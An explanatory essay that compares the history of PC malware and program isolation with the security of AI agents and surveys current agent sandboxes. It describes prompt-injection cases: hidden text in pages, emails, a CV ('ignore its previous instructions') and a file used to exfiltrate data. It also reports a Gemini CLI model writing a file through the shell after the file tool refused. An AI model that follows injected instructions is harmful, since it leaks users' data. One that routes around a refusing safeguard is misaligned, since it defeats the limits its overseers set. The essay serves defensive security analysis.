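# What the History of PC Malware and Sandboxing Predicts About When AI Agents Will Become Secure

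## The comparison between early PCs and AI agents

For most of the 1980s and 1990s, a program on a personal computer could do nearly anything to the machine, including reading every document, rewriting other programs or erasing the disk. Over about thirty years, the makers of operating systems, browsers and phones gradually restricted that freedom. AI agents are language models that run tools in a loop to reach a goal, for example by reading files, running commands or sending email. Many of them now have similar freedom, with access to everything their user has. Some security researchers expect agents to have the same problems as early PCs and need the same protections. Whether they are right depends on how closely the way agents work resembles the way those PCs worked.

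### Programs with the run of the machine

A program has *full user authority* when it can do anything its user can do. Under MS-DOS, the Microsoft operating system on most early IBM-compatible PCs, this meant access to the whole computer, because MS-DOS had no separate user accounts. A game started from a floppy disk could open the user's financial records as easily as its own files.

Wack and Carnahan (1989), in *Computer Viruses and Related Threats*, a guide for the US standards institute NIST, described PCs that typically had no access controls and no barrier between the system's memory and that of applications. Usually nothing stopped software from altering the operating system. They suggested that a lock on the office door could substitute for a login, that managers could remove the floppy drives, and that users should watch for the disk light coming on for no apparent reason. They thought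 strong technical controls were probably years away.

Windows 95 fixed part of this. It gave each of the newer 32-bit programs a region of memory that other programs could not reach, according to Microsoft's *Windows 95 Architecture Components*. But files on disk were still exposed. Microsoft's *Chapter 4*, part of a deployment guide for offices that ran both Windows 95 and the sturdier Windows NT, notes that Windows 95 lacked NT's user-set permissions for individual files.

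The reason was compatibility. Programs written for MS-DOS expected to reach files and hardware directly, and Microsoft advertised "complete backward compatibility" with them. Windows 95 even had a mode that gave one program exclusive use of the machine, for the few old programs that needed it. *DOS and Macro Virus Discussion* (hallam, 1996) quotes and replies to a mailing-list participant who wrote that it was absurd to expect anyone to abandon a hundred-odd million customers by adding protections that would make most DOS applications useless.

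Microsoft already sold a safer system than Windows 95. IEEE's *TCSEC C-Level Security Considered "Excellent"* (1995) reported that in November 1995 the trade paper InfoWorld rated the security of Windows NT Workstation 3.51 "Excellent" and that of Windows 95 "Poor", good only against accidental damage. By Microsoft's own figures, however, the next version of NT needed at least 12 megabytes of memory, while Windows 95 needed 4. It also would not run programs that required direct access to hardware, and a Windows 95 customer who wanted to switch had to install NT from scratch and reinstall every application.

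InfoWorld's "Excellent" rating measured how well NT protected one user from another. Its testers set up some users as hackers and others as targets, and checked whether the hackers could tamper with the targets' workstations. A program that the target started still ran with all of the target's authority. Wack and Carnahan had described how this could do harm on a shared computer, where a program that looks useful could quietly make the files of anyone who ran it readable by everybody. User accounts limit how much a program can reach, but within that limit it still has the user's full authority.

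That program is an example of a trojan, one of the classic kinds of malicious software. The definitions below follow Souppaya and Scarfone (2013), in *Guide to Malware Incident Prevention and Handling for Desktops and Laptops*:

- A **virus** copies itself into other programs or data files.
- A **worm** is a self-contained program that spreads by itself, usually without anyone having to run it.
- A **trojan** looks harmless, hides a malicious purpose and does not copy itself.

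Viruses in particular were a problem for the open machines. According to a NIST report published after Wack and Carnahan's guide, every virus found in general circulation targeted personal computers, beginning with Elk Cloner on the Apple II in 1981.

### One request through an agent

People have used the word "agent" in many ways. Willison (2025), in *I think “agent” may finally have a widely enough agreed upon definition*, settled on "An LLM agent runs tools in a loop to achieve a goal." A large language model (LLM) takes in text and produces text, so it cannot open a file or send an email by itself. An ordinary program around it, called the *runtime*, does that for it.

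*Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* (Pirch, Horlboge and colleagues, 2026) follows one request from start to finish, in which a user asks the agent to document next week's weather forecast in a spreadsheet.

1. The runtime assembles the *context*, meaning all the text that the model will receive. It contains the request, the earlier conversation, stored notes such as the user's location, and descriptions of the available tools.
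2. The model reads the context and produces a tool call, a structured piece of text that names a tool and its inputs. Here it names the weather service and the user's town.
3. The runtime parses that text and runs the tool.
4. The runtime appends the tool's result, the forecast, to the context and passes the whole thing back to the model.

The model then produces a second call, which writes the numbers into a spreadsheet, and the loop repeats. It stops when the model signals that the task is complete or the runtime reaches its step limit.

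The problem arises at step 4, because the forecast came from outside and now sits in the same text as the user's request. Suppose the weather page also contained an instruction to email the user's tax documents to some address. The model may follow it, and if the agent has an email tool, the runtime will send the message. This is *prompt injection*, in which an agent reads text in a web page, email or file as an instruction and follows it against its user's interest. *Defending Against Prompt Injection with DataFilter* (2025) describes a job candidate's CV that contains an instruction for the model to ignore its previous instructions and rate this candidate the best fit.

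Early work on such attacks assumed that the attacker was the person typing to the model. *Not what you've signed up for* (Greshake, 2023) showed that an attacker without direct access to the system can plant text where the model is likely to retrieve it. The demonstrations worked against Microsoft's Bing chat, among other products.

Computer security had a name for this kind of failure long before language models. Hardy's *The Confused Deputy* (1988) describes an incident from about eleven years earlier at a company that sold time on a shared computer. The company had given its compiler, a program that translates source code, permission to write in its own directory so that it could keep usage statistics. The billing records were in the same directory. Users could name a file to receive debugging output, and one user named the billing file. The compiler used its own permission to carry out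 the user's request, which destroyed the billing information.

A *confused deputy* is a program tricked into using its legitimate authority for someone else. Hardy concluded that the compiler held authority from two sources and had no way to keep them apart. The compiler did at least receive the file name through an input meant for file names. An agent under prompt injection is in a worse position, because it holds its user's authority and the instructions can come from anyone whose text reaches its context.

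Two kinds of add-on widen the opening. A *skill* is an installable package of written instructions, sometimes with scripts, that gives an agent a new ability. In the format that Agent Skills describes, a skill is a folder containing a text file of instructions. The agent loads only the skill's name and description at first, then reads the rest when a task seems to match. Anthropic (2025) developed the format and published it as an open standard that December, and by May 2026 Pirch and colleagues counted marketplaces offering more than a million skills. An *MCP server* is a program that offers tools or data to an agent through the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for such connections. Examples in the Model Context Protocol documentation include servers for files, databases, calendars and the office chat service Slack. Both kinds of add-on put third-party text into the context, and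 both can bring in code.

### Windows 95 again, or an operating system without a kernel

Steve Newman's *We're In the Windows 95 Era of AI Agent Security* (Second Thoughts, 2025) makes the historical comparison at length. It argues that any program on Windows 95 could touch any data, and developers relied on this, so closing off access would have broken thousands of programs. Microsoft and the antivirus companies could only block one trick at a time. For example, early viruses attached their code to the end of a program file, so antivirus software began to look for files that had grown. The Chernobyl virus got around this check by putting its code into unused gaps in the middle of the file. Microsoft never repaired Windows 95 and instead moved its customers to the NT line, which took until Windows XP in the 2000s.

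Newman thinks agents, like Windows 95, are insecure because their usefulness comes from being able to do anything. In one of his examples, researchers carried out 14 attacks on assistants built on Google's Gemini model by hiding instructions in emails, shared documents and calendar invitations. Some of the attacks got the assistant to steal information from an inbox or turn on a furnace. In another example, a Reddit comment written in white text on a white background led the Comet browser's agent to give away a password for a test account.

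The comparison seems right about authority and commercial pressure, but its account of the cure is too simple. NT added file permissions and separate users, but as the InfoWorld test shows, each program still ran with the full authority of whoever started it. Even if everyone had moved to NT, a trojan could have read its victim's documents.

An attacker generally had to get code onto a Windows 95 machine and have someone run it, whereas a sentence in a calendar invitation can be enough to compromise an AI agent. Newman points out that secure operating system designs were mature by 1995, while nobody yet knows how to make a language model secure by design.

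Pirch and colleagues compare early PCs and AI agents part by part. They cover OpenClaw, an open-source agent from November 2025 that runs on the user's own computer, and other agents built like it. They leave out coding agents, whose makers control the environment more tightly. The first two columns of the table list their eight correspondences, and the third applies each one to the weather request.

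| Part of the agent | Counterpart in an operating system | In the weather request |
|---|---|---|
| Language model | User (untrusted) | Asks for the forecast, then for the spreadsheet |
| Runtime | Kernel | Carries out or refuses each call |
| Tools | System calls | Weather lookup, file writing |
| Skills | Programs | Instructions for laying out a report |
| Context | Memory | The request and the forecast so far |
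| Files | Storage | The finished spreadsheet |
| Gateway | Network | The chat channel that brings the request in |
| Timed triggers | Scheduler | Would repeat the job every Monday |

The kernel is the core of an operating system, and a system call is a program's request for the kernel to do something the program cannot do directly, such as write to the disk. A good kernel enforces its boundaries however foolish or hostile the user is. Similarly, a secure runtime must enforce its boundaries even when an attacker has completely deceived the model. This requires a *reference monitor*, a component that checks every access, cannot be tampered with and is small enough to verify.

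Many of the agents Pirch and colleagues looked at have nothing of the sort. The model's output, the tools and the file access all share one trust zone, and some of the rules are only instructions in the model's context. All four agents the team attacked had at least one serious vulnerability.

Two rows of the table fit less well than the others. An operating system lets users do anything with their own files, but the model has no files of its own and works on those of the person who installed it. A runtime that treated the model as a kernel treats a user would therefore still give it access to that person's whole account. The model needs fewer rights than its owner, and someone has to work out which rights it needs for each task.

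Skills are the other row where the comparison fits poorly. A program does what its code specifies, whereas a skill only describes how to reach a goal. Pirch and colleagues note that the same skill can lead to different tool calls depending on the model and the rest of the context. You therefore learn less from inspecting a skill before installation than from inspecting a program.

### Available, default, required

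It helps to consider each protection separately and ask which of three stages it has reached. A protection is *available* when a user can switch it on, *default* when it is on unless someone switches it off, and *required* when ordinary users and developers cannot opt out of it. The more common term "hardened", which means that a system's makers have closed off the easy attacks, is too vague to date.

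A bank can protect logins by sending one-time codes to customers' phones. This protection is available if customers can turn it on in the settings, the default if new accounts start with it on but customers can turn it off, and required if the bank accepts no login without a code. The technology is the same in each case, but it protects only the accounts of a few careful customers when it is available and every account when it is required.

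The same scale applies to the cases above. In 1995, PC buyers could get file permissions by paying for NT, but permissions were far from the default on home computers. A *sandbox* is an enforced boundary that limits which files, network addresses and system functions a program can reach. OpenClaw can run its tools in one, but the sandbox is off until the user turns it on. At the protocol level, approval dialogs for MCP tools are also available but not the default, since the Model Context Protocol documentation lists them among the things an application *can* add.

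The *lag* is the time from a platform's release or its first mass attack to each of these stages. On PCs, it was often many years. Some of the pressures that led to PC protections may also apply to agents, while others may have been specific to the PC business. So the question is which parts of the PC sequence should recur for agents, and how fast.

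## How PCs, browsers and phones came to isolate programs

Computer scientists had worked out how to confine a program several years before anyone sold a personal computer. PC makers mostly ignored the idea, and it reached the public through browsers and phones instead.

### The reference monitor and least privilege

In the early 1970s the US Air Force wanted people with different security clearances to share one computer. *Computer Security Technology Planning Study. Volume 2* (Anderson, 1972) reports that older machines had handled secrets safely because they served one user at a time, so operators could isolate each job. On a shared machine, several users' programs sat in memory together and only the operating system kept them apart. A hostile user could write a program to attack the operating system.

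*Computer Security Technology Planning Study* (Anderson, 1972), the summary volume of the same work, recommended a reference monitor as the defense. In effect, the monitor uses a table with a row for every user or program and a column for every file, device or other program. Each cell lists what the user or program in that row may do to the item in that column, such as read, change or run it. The monitor checks the cell on every access and refuses anything not listed there. It must be tamper-proof, because an attacker could otherwise switch it off. It must check every program, because any exempt program becomes part of the security machinery and needs the same scrutiny. It must also be small enough to test completely, because otherwise nobody can know that it works.

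Anderson found that the commercial systems of the day did not meet these requirements. Under Honeywell's GCOS III, for example, the hardware kept each program inside its own area of memory. But when a program needed to read or write data, the operating system did the work for it with that check suspended. The operating system had between 200,000 and 300,000 instructions, far too many for it to be verified as the monitor itself.

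By 1975 computer scientists also had a rule for filling in the table, called *least privilege*. Each program and user should have only the access the job requires. A chess game needs the screen, the keyboard and perhaps one file of saved games, so it should get only those.

Anderson thought manufacturers ignored all this because they designed for a benign world in which any violation was an accident, and considered deliberate attacks unrealistic for commercial customers. Anderson warned that if designers left security out of a system at the start, there was "little chance that it can be made secure by retrofit."

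Many of the programs on a PC came from strangers, and nothing isolated them from each other. Assuming that programs were benign probably seemed reasonable again because a PC had one owner and no other users to keep out.

In *Computer Security in the Real World*, first written in 2000, Lampson (2020) mostly blames buyers for bad security. They complained about it but would not give up money, features or convenience to improve it. A secure system takes longer to build, so it always lacks the latest features. When a program has too little access, work stops and someone notices at once, but nobody notices too much access until an audit or an attack. Every complaint therefore pushes permissions toward more access.

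Lampson infers from this behavior that bad security did people little harm, while admitting that no accurate data existed. The inference is weak where an infected PC mostly harmed people other than its owner, but it is still accurate as a description of what sold. *Perspectives on security* (Lampson, 2015) lists pairs of opposed goals and reports that, in practice, convenience won over security and sharing won over isolation.

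### From Windows 95 to NT, with everyone an administrator

Windows NT 3.1 appeared in 1993 with much of what Anderson had asked for, including permissions on individual files. It also let people use a computer without having full control of it. Microsoft's *The Long-Term Impact of User Account Control* calls this a radical departure, because Windows 3.1, 95, 98 and Me did not support users with low privileges. Most home users got the NT design only with Windows XP, in October 2001.

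XP's default accounts then removed most of the benefit. Microsoft's *Why User Account Control?* explains that Windows 2000 and XP made every new account an *administrator*, meaning a user who can change any file or setting on the machine. The kernel could now refuse a program's request, but for most home users it seldom did, because their programs ran with administrator rights.

Compatibility was again the cause. Programs from the Windows 95 era saved their settings in system folders, which only an administrator could change on NT. Others quit at startup if the user wasn't an administrator, even though they did nothing that required administrator rights. *A Black-Box Tracing Technique to Identify Causes of Least-Privilege Incompatibilities* (Chen, Dunagan and colleagues, 2005) cites a Microsoft support article listing 188 programs that failed without those rights. TurboTax needed them, as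 did children's programs such as Bob the Builder and, according to eWeek's *Users Overlook XPs Non-Admin Security*, "Rugrats Totally Angelica Boredom Buster Program". Microsoft conceded that most of its own employees administered their own machines and usually worked as administrators all day.

Chen and colleagues modified the XP kernel to measure how much these programs depended on administrator rights. Whenever a security check succeeded for an administrator, the kernel repeated it as if for an ordinary user and logged it if it failed. In three two-hour recordings of normal office work, Windows made between 900,000 and 1.8 million checks, of which only 2,000 to 3,000 failed when repeated. The team then ran eight problem programs from ordinary accounts and forced just the logged checks to succeed. All eight worked in the parts the team tried.

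So the programs were written to require far more authority than they needed. Fixing any one of them was fairly easy, but it was hard to get hundreds of companies to do it because their customers already ran as administrators and saw nothing wrong.

Microsoft changed the default in Windows Vista, which reached consumers in 2007, fourteen years after NT 3.1. A feature called User Account Control started even an administrator's programs with ordinary rights and asked for approval when one needed more. This protected the operating system better, but not the user's own documents.

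### What infection rates can and cannot show

Microsoft published unusually good data on whether newer versions of Windows were safer. Its Malicious Software Removal Tool ran monthly on hundreds of millions of PCs, and Microsoft counted how many of them the tool cleaned per 1,000 runs. Microsoft compared Vista and XP, each with its latest service pack, and reported that Vista's rate was 61.9 percent lower in the first half of 2009.

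Microsoft's Security Intelligence Report for the first half of 2013 is more useful, because it also shows how many PCs encountered malware, whether or not the malware infected them. The figures below are for the second quarter.

| Windows version | PCs cleaned per 1,000 | PCs that encountered malware |
|---|---|---|
| XP | 9.1 | 16.3% |
| Vista | 5.5 | 16.5% |
| Windows 7 | 4.9 | 19.1% |
| Windows 8 | 1.6 | 12.4% |

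XP machines encountered about 31 percent more malware than Windows 8 machines but had more than five times the infection rate. Adjusting for exposure leaves a gap of roughly four to one. This estimate is rough because the infection and exposure figures come from different sets of PCs, but exposure alone can hardly explain the difference in infection rates.

Other factors can explain part of the difference in infection rates between Windows versions. PCs that never ran up-to-date antivirus software were 7.1 times as likely to be infected as those that always did, and Windows 8 came with Microsoft's antivirus built in. People and companies also used the versions differently. The 64-bit edition of Vista had an infection rate of 8.8, close to XP's, while the 32-bit edition had a rate of 5.0. Both editions handled accounts the same way, so the difference must come from something about their owners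 or their software. Microsoft, which was due to end support for XP in April 2014, also had a commercial interest in the comparison.

Newer versions of Windows usually had lower infection rates, but that order broke down in the last quarter of 2013, when a trojan called Rotbrow spread widely. Microsoft cleaned 32.4 of every 1,000 Vista machines that quarter, compared with 25.9 for Windows 7 and 24.2 for XP. A trojan gets in because someone installs it, and none of the three versions confined an installed desktop program. Microsoft's *Latest data shows newer versions of Windows have lower malware infection rates* reports that the usual order had returned by late 2014.

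The newer versions were harder to break into through flaws in Windows itself, which probably explains much of the gap. The numbers are poor evidence about the effect of isolation, because none of the four versions isolated ordinary desktop programs from each other.

### The Java sandbox

The first sandbox that many people used came with the web. In 1996 Sun Microsystems released Java, a programming language. Small Java programs called *applets* could run inside a web page. Visitors did not choose to install an applet, so Sun assumed it might be hostile. An applet could draw in its part of the page and contact the server it came from, but it could not read or write files on the visitor's disk.

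Three pieces of software enforced this. A verifier inspected the applet's code before it ran, a loader kept the applet from replacing Java's own components, and a security manager checked sensitive operations such as opening a file. Lampson notes that every program reachable from inside any sandbox must guard against attacks by the code running there, which is hard to get right.

Java applets had a sandbox from the start, but they could reach a very large library of Sun's code, which ran in the same process with full user authority. A mistake almost anywhere in that library could let an applet escape the sandbox, so the design failed Anderson's requirement that the monitor be small enough to test. Developers also wanted access to files, and from 1997 an applet with a trusted signature could run entirely outside the sandbox. According to Microsoft's tracking of exploit families, attackers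 were still exploiting a 2012 Java flaw at the end of 2013. Oracle, Java's later owner, dropped the browser plug-in in 2018.

### How Chromium contains a hostile web page

Until 2008, the major browsers kept the structure of NCSA Mosaic, a browser from 1993, and ran as a single program. That program downloaded pages, decoded images, ran scripts, stored passwords and saved files. An attacker who found a bug in the image decoder could take over the whole program and do anything the user could do.

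Google released its Chrome browser in September 2008, built on an open-source project called Chromium. Chromium Blog's *A new approach to browser security* (2008) starts from the admission that perfect code is almost impossible in a project of that size. The team therefore assumed that attackers would find bugs and tried to limit what they could gain from them. Barth, Jackson and Reis, in *The Security Architecture of the Chromium Browser*, describe how. They split the browser into a *rendering engine*, which handles web content inside a sandbox, and a *browser kernel*, which acts for the user. Loading a page goes roughly like this:

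1. The browser kernel fetches the page from the network and passes the raw text to a rendering engine. Each tab generally has its own.
2. The rendering engine does the dangerous work. It interprets the page, decodes the images, runs the scripts and produces a finished picture.
3. The kernel copies that picture onto the screen. It forwards keystrokes to the engine only while the user is typing into the page.
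4. For anything else, such as another web address or a download, the engine must send the kernel a request. The kernel checks the request against what it has allowed that engine to do.

The design puts the code most likely to contain bugs where a bug does the least harm. The rendering engine decodes even the small icon that a website shows in the browser's frame, so that a malformed icon cannot be used to attack the kernel.

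File uploads show how the kernel grants access. When the user clicks an upload button, the kernel displays the file picker. Choosing a file gives the engine access to it, so the user sees no extra warning. A hijacked engine cannot upload files the user hasn't picked, such as a tax return.

On Windows, Chromium enforced the boundary with existing NT features. *Browser Security* (Reis, Barth and Pizano, 2009) lists a restricted security token, a separate invisible desktop and a restricted job object. Windows checks the token when a program tries to open a file, and Chromium's restricted version fails almost every check. The separate desktop keeps the engine from interfering with other programs' windows, and the job object stops it from starting new programs. Chromium used the token, which NT's designers had built to distinguish between users, to separate two halves of one program. The protection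 did not cover drives in the old FAT32 format, common on USB sticks, because that format does not store permissions.

To estimate the benefit, Barth and colleagues took 129 security flaws patched in Internet Explorer, Firefox and Safari between July 2007 and July 2008 and worked out which part of Chromium each would have been in. They placed 87 of them, or 67.4 percent, in the sandboxed rendering engine. Of the 54 flaws that let an attacker run any code, 38 (70.4 percent) would have been in the rendering engine and 11 in the browser kernel. They could not classify the other 5.

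The 70 percent figure is the share of known flaws that the design would have contained, and the share of attacks could have been quite different. Barth, Jackson and Reis (2008) cautioned in a blog post that the number of vulnerabilities is not an ideal measure, since some of Firefox's entries each covered 20 or 30 separate bugs. The estimate also holds only if the sandbox itself has no holes. More sandboxing would not have helped much with the remaining flaws, because 8 of the 11 kernel flaws came from careless handling of requests that a browser has to make somewhere.

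The team also got an unplanned test before the first public release, when it found that a flaw in Chromium's handling of XML, a document format, let a web page pull in content from other addresses. The kernel blocked the team's test page from retrieving a file from the user's disk but let it retrieve a page from another website.

That second result reflected a known limit of the 2008 design, which protected the user's files from the web but not one website from another. An attacker who took over a rendering engine could steal the user's cookies for every site. Other researchers had built browsers with stricter separation, such as Tahoma and DarpaBrowser, but these broke many existing sites. Barth and colleagues decided that the restrictions had to be invisible to websites, and they checked the 500 most popular ones by hand. For the same reason, the browser ran plug-ins such as Flash outside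 the sandbox by default, with the user's full permissions.

Chrome closed most of these gaps over the next decade. Google ended support for the old plug-in interface in 2015. In 2018 it gave each site its own process by default on desktop computers, months after researchers disclosed Spectre, a processor flaw that could let one site's code read another's data from memory.

### Phones had no old programs to protect

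Apple opened the iPhone to outside developers in July 2008, and the first Android phone went on sale that October. Both systems put every outside app in its own sandbox from the start.

An iPhone app gets a private folder and cannot open another app's. When it needs something shared, such as a photo, it goes through a system service. Android gets a similar result from an old feature of Linux, the operating system it is built on. Linux gives each human user a number and keeps different users' files apart, and Android gives each app its own number. A game therefore has no more access to the banking app's files than one employee on a shared computer has to another's. InfoWorld tested the same kind of boundary in 1995 on Windows NT, where it separated people's files.

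Neither company had to persuade anyone to rewrite old software, because there was none. Developers who wanted to reach phone users had to write for the sandbox.

Android did leave one part open, which shows what would have happened if it had left the rest open too. Early Android phones kept photos, music and downloads in shared storage, and apps could read far more of it than they needed. Developers came to rely on this access. Google began to restrict it in 2019 and removed the opt-out a year later, but only for apps built for the newest version of Android. Closing the gap took about twelve years, even though Android had been strict about nearly everything else.

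### Sandboxes for the Mac and Windows

Apple tried to bring the iPhone's approach to the Mac, which had decades of existing programs, by introducing the App Sandbox in 2011. A developer declares in advance what a program needs, such as the camera or the network, and the system blocks the rest. As in Chromium, a program gets access to a file when the user chooses it in the system's file picker.

The sandbox was optional for Mac programs in general, but Apple required it in its new Mac App Store. Apple set a deadline of November 2011, moved it to March 2012 and began enforcing the requirement that June. Programs that worked across the whole disk had the most trouble. In 2014 the software company Panic took its web-development tool Coda out of the store because of the sandbox, and Bare Bones Software withdrew its text editor BBEdit the same year. Both companies kept selling directly to customers.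 BBEdit came back in 2019, after Apple loosened some of the rules.

These companies lost some sales by leaving the store, but they could still sell Mac software outside it. An iPhone developer who objected to the sandbox had no other way to sell iPhone apps.

Windows 8, released in October 2012, ran apps from the new Windows Store in a sandbox called AppContainer, while older desktop programs ran as before. Developers could therefore ignore the sandbox, and many did.

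Microsoft also sold a version without that escape. Windows RT, for tablets with phone-type processors, ran only Store apps and a few of Microsoft's own desktop programs. It looked like Windows but could not run the programs buyers already owned. Within a year Microsoft wrote off $900 million on unsold Surface RT tablets, and by early 2015 it had stopped making them. Isolation was only one cause, since existing programs would not have run on those processors anyway and the store had few apps. Still, RT shows that a new platform with strict isolation can fail if people buy it expecting it to work like the old one.

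The next attempt, Windows 10 S in 2017, ran on ordinary PCs and again allowed only programs from the Store. In 2018 Microsoft turned it into a setting called S mode, which users could permanently turn off for free. S mode controlled where programs came from more than what they could do, because by then the Store accepted repackaged desktop programs that ran outside AppContainer.

Despite this work, desktop computers still lack strong boundaries between programs, as Alpert (2025) observes in *I don't want AI agents controlling my laptop*. Some protections exist, such as the permission a program needs to record the screen. Separate user accounts would work as a boundary, but in practice people do everything under one account. Alpert identifies the browser as an exception because it isolates websites from one another.

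### Replacement or retrofit

Anderson's warning about retrofits has been fairly accurate over fifty years. The table divides isolation into three stages (available, default and required) and dates each platform from when outside developers could first write programs for it.

| Programs | Platform opened | When isolation arrived |
|---|---|---|
| Java applets | 1996 | Required at once, with an exit for signed applets from 1997 |
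| iPhone apps | 2008 | Required at once |
| Android apps | 2008 | Required at once, except for shared storage (2019–2020) |
| Web pages in Chrome | 2008 | Required at once for the user's files; default between sites on desktops in 2018 |
| Mac programs | 2001 (Mac OS X) | Available in 2011; required in the Mac App Store in 2012; optional elsewhere |
| Windows programs | 1993 (Windows NT) | Available to new Store apps in 2012; not the default for desktop programs |

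Only new platforms required isolation from the start. The two older desktop systems took at least ten years to make it available, and neither requires it for all programs.

Chrome was a new browser, but it had to display a web that was already fifteen years old. It could add a sandbox without breaking existing sites because the web's rules had never let sites read a visitor's files. The sandbox only stopped bugs from getting around that rule, so honest sites lost nothing. The same restriction hurt desktop programs because they had relied on open access for years.

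Isolation was hard to add to Firefox because many of its add-ons reached directly into the browser's internals and assumed that everything ran as one program. Mozilla, which makes Firefox, began moving web pages into separate processes in 2016, eight years after Chrome. In November 2017 it stopped supporting the old kind of add-on. The retrofit succeeded, but Mozilla had to break many of the add-ons its most devoted users had installed.

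So a platform's age matters less than how much existing software depends on the access that isolation would remove. New platforms usually isolate programs well because no software depends on that access yet. This conclusion rests on only a few cases, and they are not independent, since Apple and Google borrowed from earlier designs and from each other. Phones also differed from PCs in other ways. Most importantly, Apple controlled every way to install an app on an iPhone.

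Still, isolation came immediately only where nothing depended on open access. Elsewhere it took eight years in Firefox, ten in Chrome and about twelve for Android's storage, and it remains unfinished in Windows after more than thirty. AI agents are a new platform, which should shorten the delay, but people are building on them quickly, and each skill that relies on the user's full authority will make it harder to restrict agents later.

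## Isolation for AI agents as it stands

Claude Code, one of the most widely used coding agents, got an optional sandbox about eight months after its release. Windows and the Mac took ten years or more to offer one for ordinary programs. As of December 2026, most well-known agents have some form of isolation, but it is off by default in several, and what it covers varies by product.

| Agent | What the boundary covers | Mechanism | Stage |
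|---|---|---|---|
| Codex (OpenAI) | File writes, commands, network | Operating-system sandbox | Default |
| Claude Code (Anthropic) | File writes, commands, network | Seatbelt on Macs, bubblewrap on Linux | Available |
| Gemini CLI (Google) | Writes by the file tool; more if the user turns on a sandbox | Check inside the tool; optional sandbox | Available |
| Claude Cowork (Anthropic) | Code that the agent runs | Virtual machine | Required, except for local add-ons |
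| Dots (OpenAI) | The user's own computer | Separate computer in the cloud | Required |
| Muse (Meta) | Unclear | Unclear | Unclear |
| Browser agents | Web pages, but not the agent that moves between them | The browser's sandbox | Required for pages only |
| OpenClaw | Tools | Optional sandbox | Available |

### Coding agents

A coding agent works through a *shell*, a text interface that can start any program on the machine. So without a sandbox, the agent has all of the user's permissions.

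When Anthropic released Claude Code in February 2025, the agent could read files freely but needed the user's approval to change a file, run a command or use the network. According to Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products*, users stopped paying attention to the approval prompts within weeks. That October the company added a sandbox. It uses Seatbelt, a macOS feature that restricts what a program can do, and bubblewrap, a Linux tool that limits what a program can see of the system. The sandboxed agent can still read files, but it can write only in the project folder and has no network access by default.

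The sandbox cut permission prompts by 84 percent because the agent no longer needed approval for each step inside it. Most PC protections, by contrast, made computers less convenient to use. User Account Control added prompts, and the Mac's App Sandbox broke programs that people liked. An agent's sandbox can make the product more convenient, which gives vendors a commercial reason to turn it on.

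*Ring-0 by Default* (Li, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested recent versions of three coding agents and found that Anthropic's Claude Code still relied on approval prompts rather than a sandbox by default, while Codex's default mode used a sandbox enforced by the operating system's kernel.

*Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) describes Codex's default sandbox. The agent can write only in the workspace, has no network access and must request approval for anything beyond that. Users can remove these limits by switching to Full Access mode.

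OpenAI goes further with its own staff. *Running Codex safely at OpenAI* (OpenAI, 2026) describes administrator settings that employees cannot override and that allow only the read-only and workspace modes. Codex can connect to expected web addresses, needs approval for unfamiliar ones and cannot reach some, such as the text-sharing site Pastebin. Some common commands may still run outside the sandbox. Isolation is therefore almost required at OpenAI, and any company that manages its employees' computers could do the same without waiting for OpenAI to change the public default.

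Neither company's sandbox, as described, stops the agent from reading the user's other files. An agent fixing a website could open a tax return in another folder, which an iPhone app could not do. The network block keeps the agent from sending the return to a stranger, so a user who approves a network connection gives up much of the protection.

Li and colleagues found a boundary in Gemini CLI, Google's coding agent, that was easy to get around. The file tool refused to write outside the project folder, even in the mode that skips approval prompts, but the shell had no such check in that mode. When the researchers gave the task to a real model, it wrote the file through the shell in all five trials, in four of them after the file tool had refused. The model did this just to finish its task, without any attacker involved.

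A sandbox can also start too late. Between mid-2025 and January 2026, Anthropic received three reports of flaws that let code run before Claude Code had asked whether the user trusted the project. In the simplest case, an attacker put a settings file containing a command into a shared project. Claude Code read the file at startup and ran the command before asking the question. It now waits for the user's answer before reading such files.

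### Agents for people who do not program

Anthropic did not expect office workers to be able to judge shell commands, so it gave Claude Cowork, its agent for general office work, stronger isolation. Cowork runs code in a *virtual machine*, a simulated computer with its own operating system. The only folders on the real computer that are visible from inside it are the one the user chooses to share and Claude's own settings folder, and passwords and keys stay outside the virtual machine.

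Cowork at first ran the whole agent in the virtual machine, so any problem starting the virtual machine made Cowork unusable. Anthropic then moved the agent's main loop outside, and the virtual machine now runs only the code the agent executes. Anthropic also moved local MCP servers outside, partly because some need access to databases and other programs on the user's computer. These servers now run like any other software the user installs. Java made a similar exception for signed applets.

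The first version of Cowork's network filter let the agent contact Anthropic's servers, which Cowork needs to work, without checking whose account key each request carried. An outside researcher hid instructions and an Anthropic account key in a file. Claude followed the instructions and uploaded the user's other files to the account that the key belonged to. The filter allowed the upload because the address was approved. It now also checks that each request carries Cowork's own key. Anthropic notes that the virtual machine itself did not fail, and that the part that did was one Anthropic had written.

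Each of OpenAI's Dots runs on its own computer in the cloud instead of the user's computer, according to the developer slabb in *Always-on agents arrived this week. Here's the gate for what they read*. A Dot therefore can't access files on the user's laptop unless the user supplies them. But it can send email and make purchases through accounts the user connects, as Fortune reported in *OpenAI ramps up fight with Meta Muse* (December 2026). For an agent like this, the permissions on those accounts matter more than the isolation of its computer. Too little is publicly known about Muse, Meta's competing agent, to place it at any stage.

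Browser agents have a similar problem. The browser keeps websites apart, but an agent working for the user can carry information between them by reading one tab and typing into another. The Reddit comment that got the Comet agent to give away a password did not exploit a flaw in the browser's sandbox. In December 2025 Google announced a restriction that limits Chrome's own agent to websites related to the user's task. That is closer to the right boundary, although some component has to decide which sites are related.

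### Microsoft Execution Containers

Each of these companies built its own boundary and made its own mistakes. Microsoft wants Windows to supply a boundary for everybody. Its *Windows platform security for AI agents* (2026) introduced Microsoft Execution Containers (MXC) as a preview in June. The stated aim was to let agents do useful work without giving them the full authority of the user's session.

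In October the company announced the general release in a blog post, *Microsoft Execution Containers*. Its example is a coding agent that has to update a website. The agent needs to change the site's files, and it may need to read the settings of the live server, but it should not alter those settings. With MXC, the job goes like this:

1. A developer or administrator writes a policy that lists the files and network addresses the job requires. Here it allows reading and writing in the website's folder, use of the development tools, and reading the server settings.
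2. The developer chooses what to contain. It can be the code that the model writes, a single tool, a plugin or the entire agent.
3. MXC selects a suitable container and runs the chosen part inside it.
4. Suppose the model decides that the quickest solution is to change the server settings. The container blocks the change, because the policy allows only reading.
5. The agent cannot give itself more access, because the policy is stored where the agent has no control over it.

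The strength of the boundary depends on the container. InfoQ's *Windows Platform Security and the Race to Secure AI Agents* (2026) describes a range that starts with restrictions on a single process and continues with a separate session. Microsoft also planned Linux containers and micro virtual machines, which are small and start quickly.

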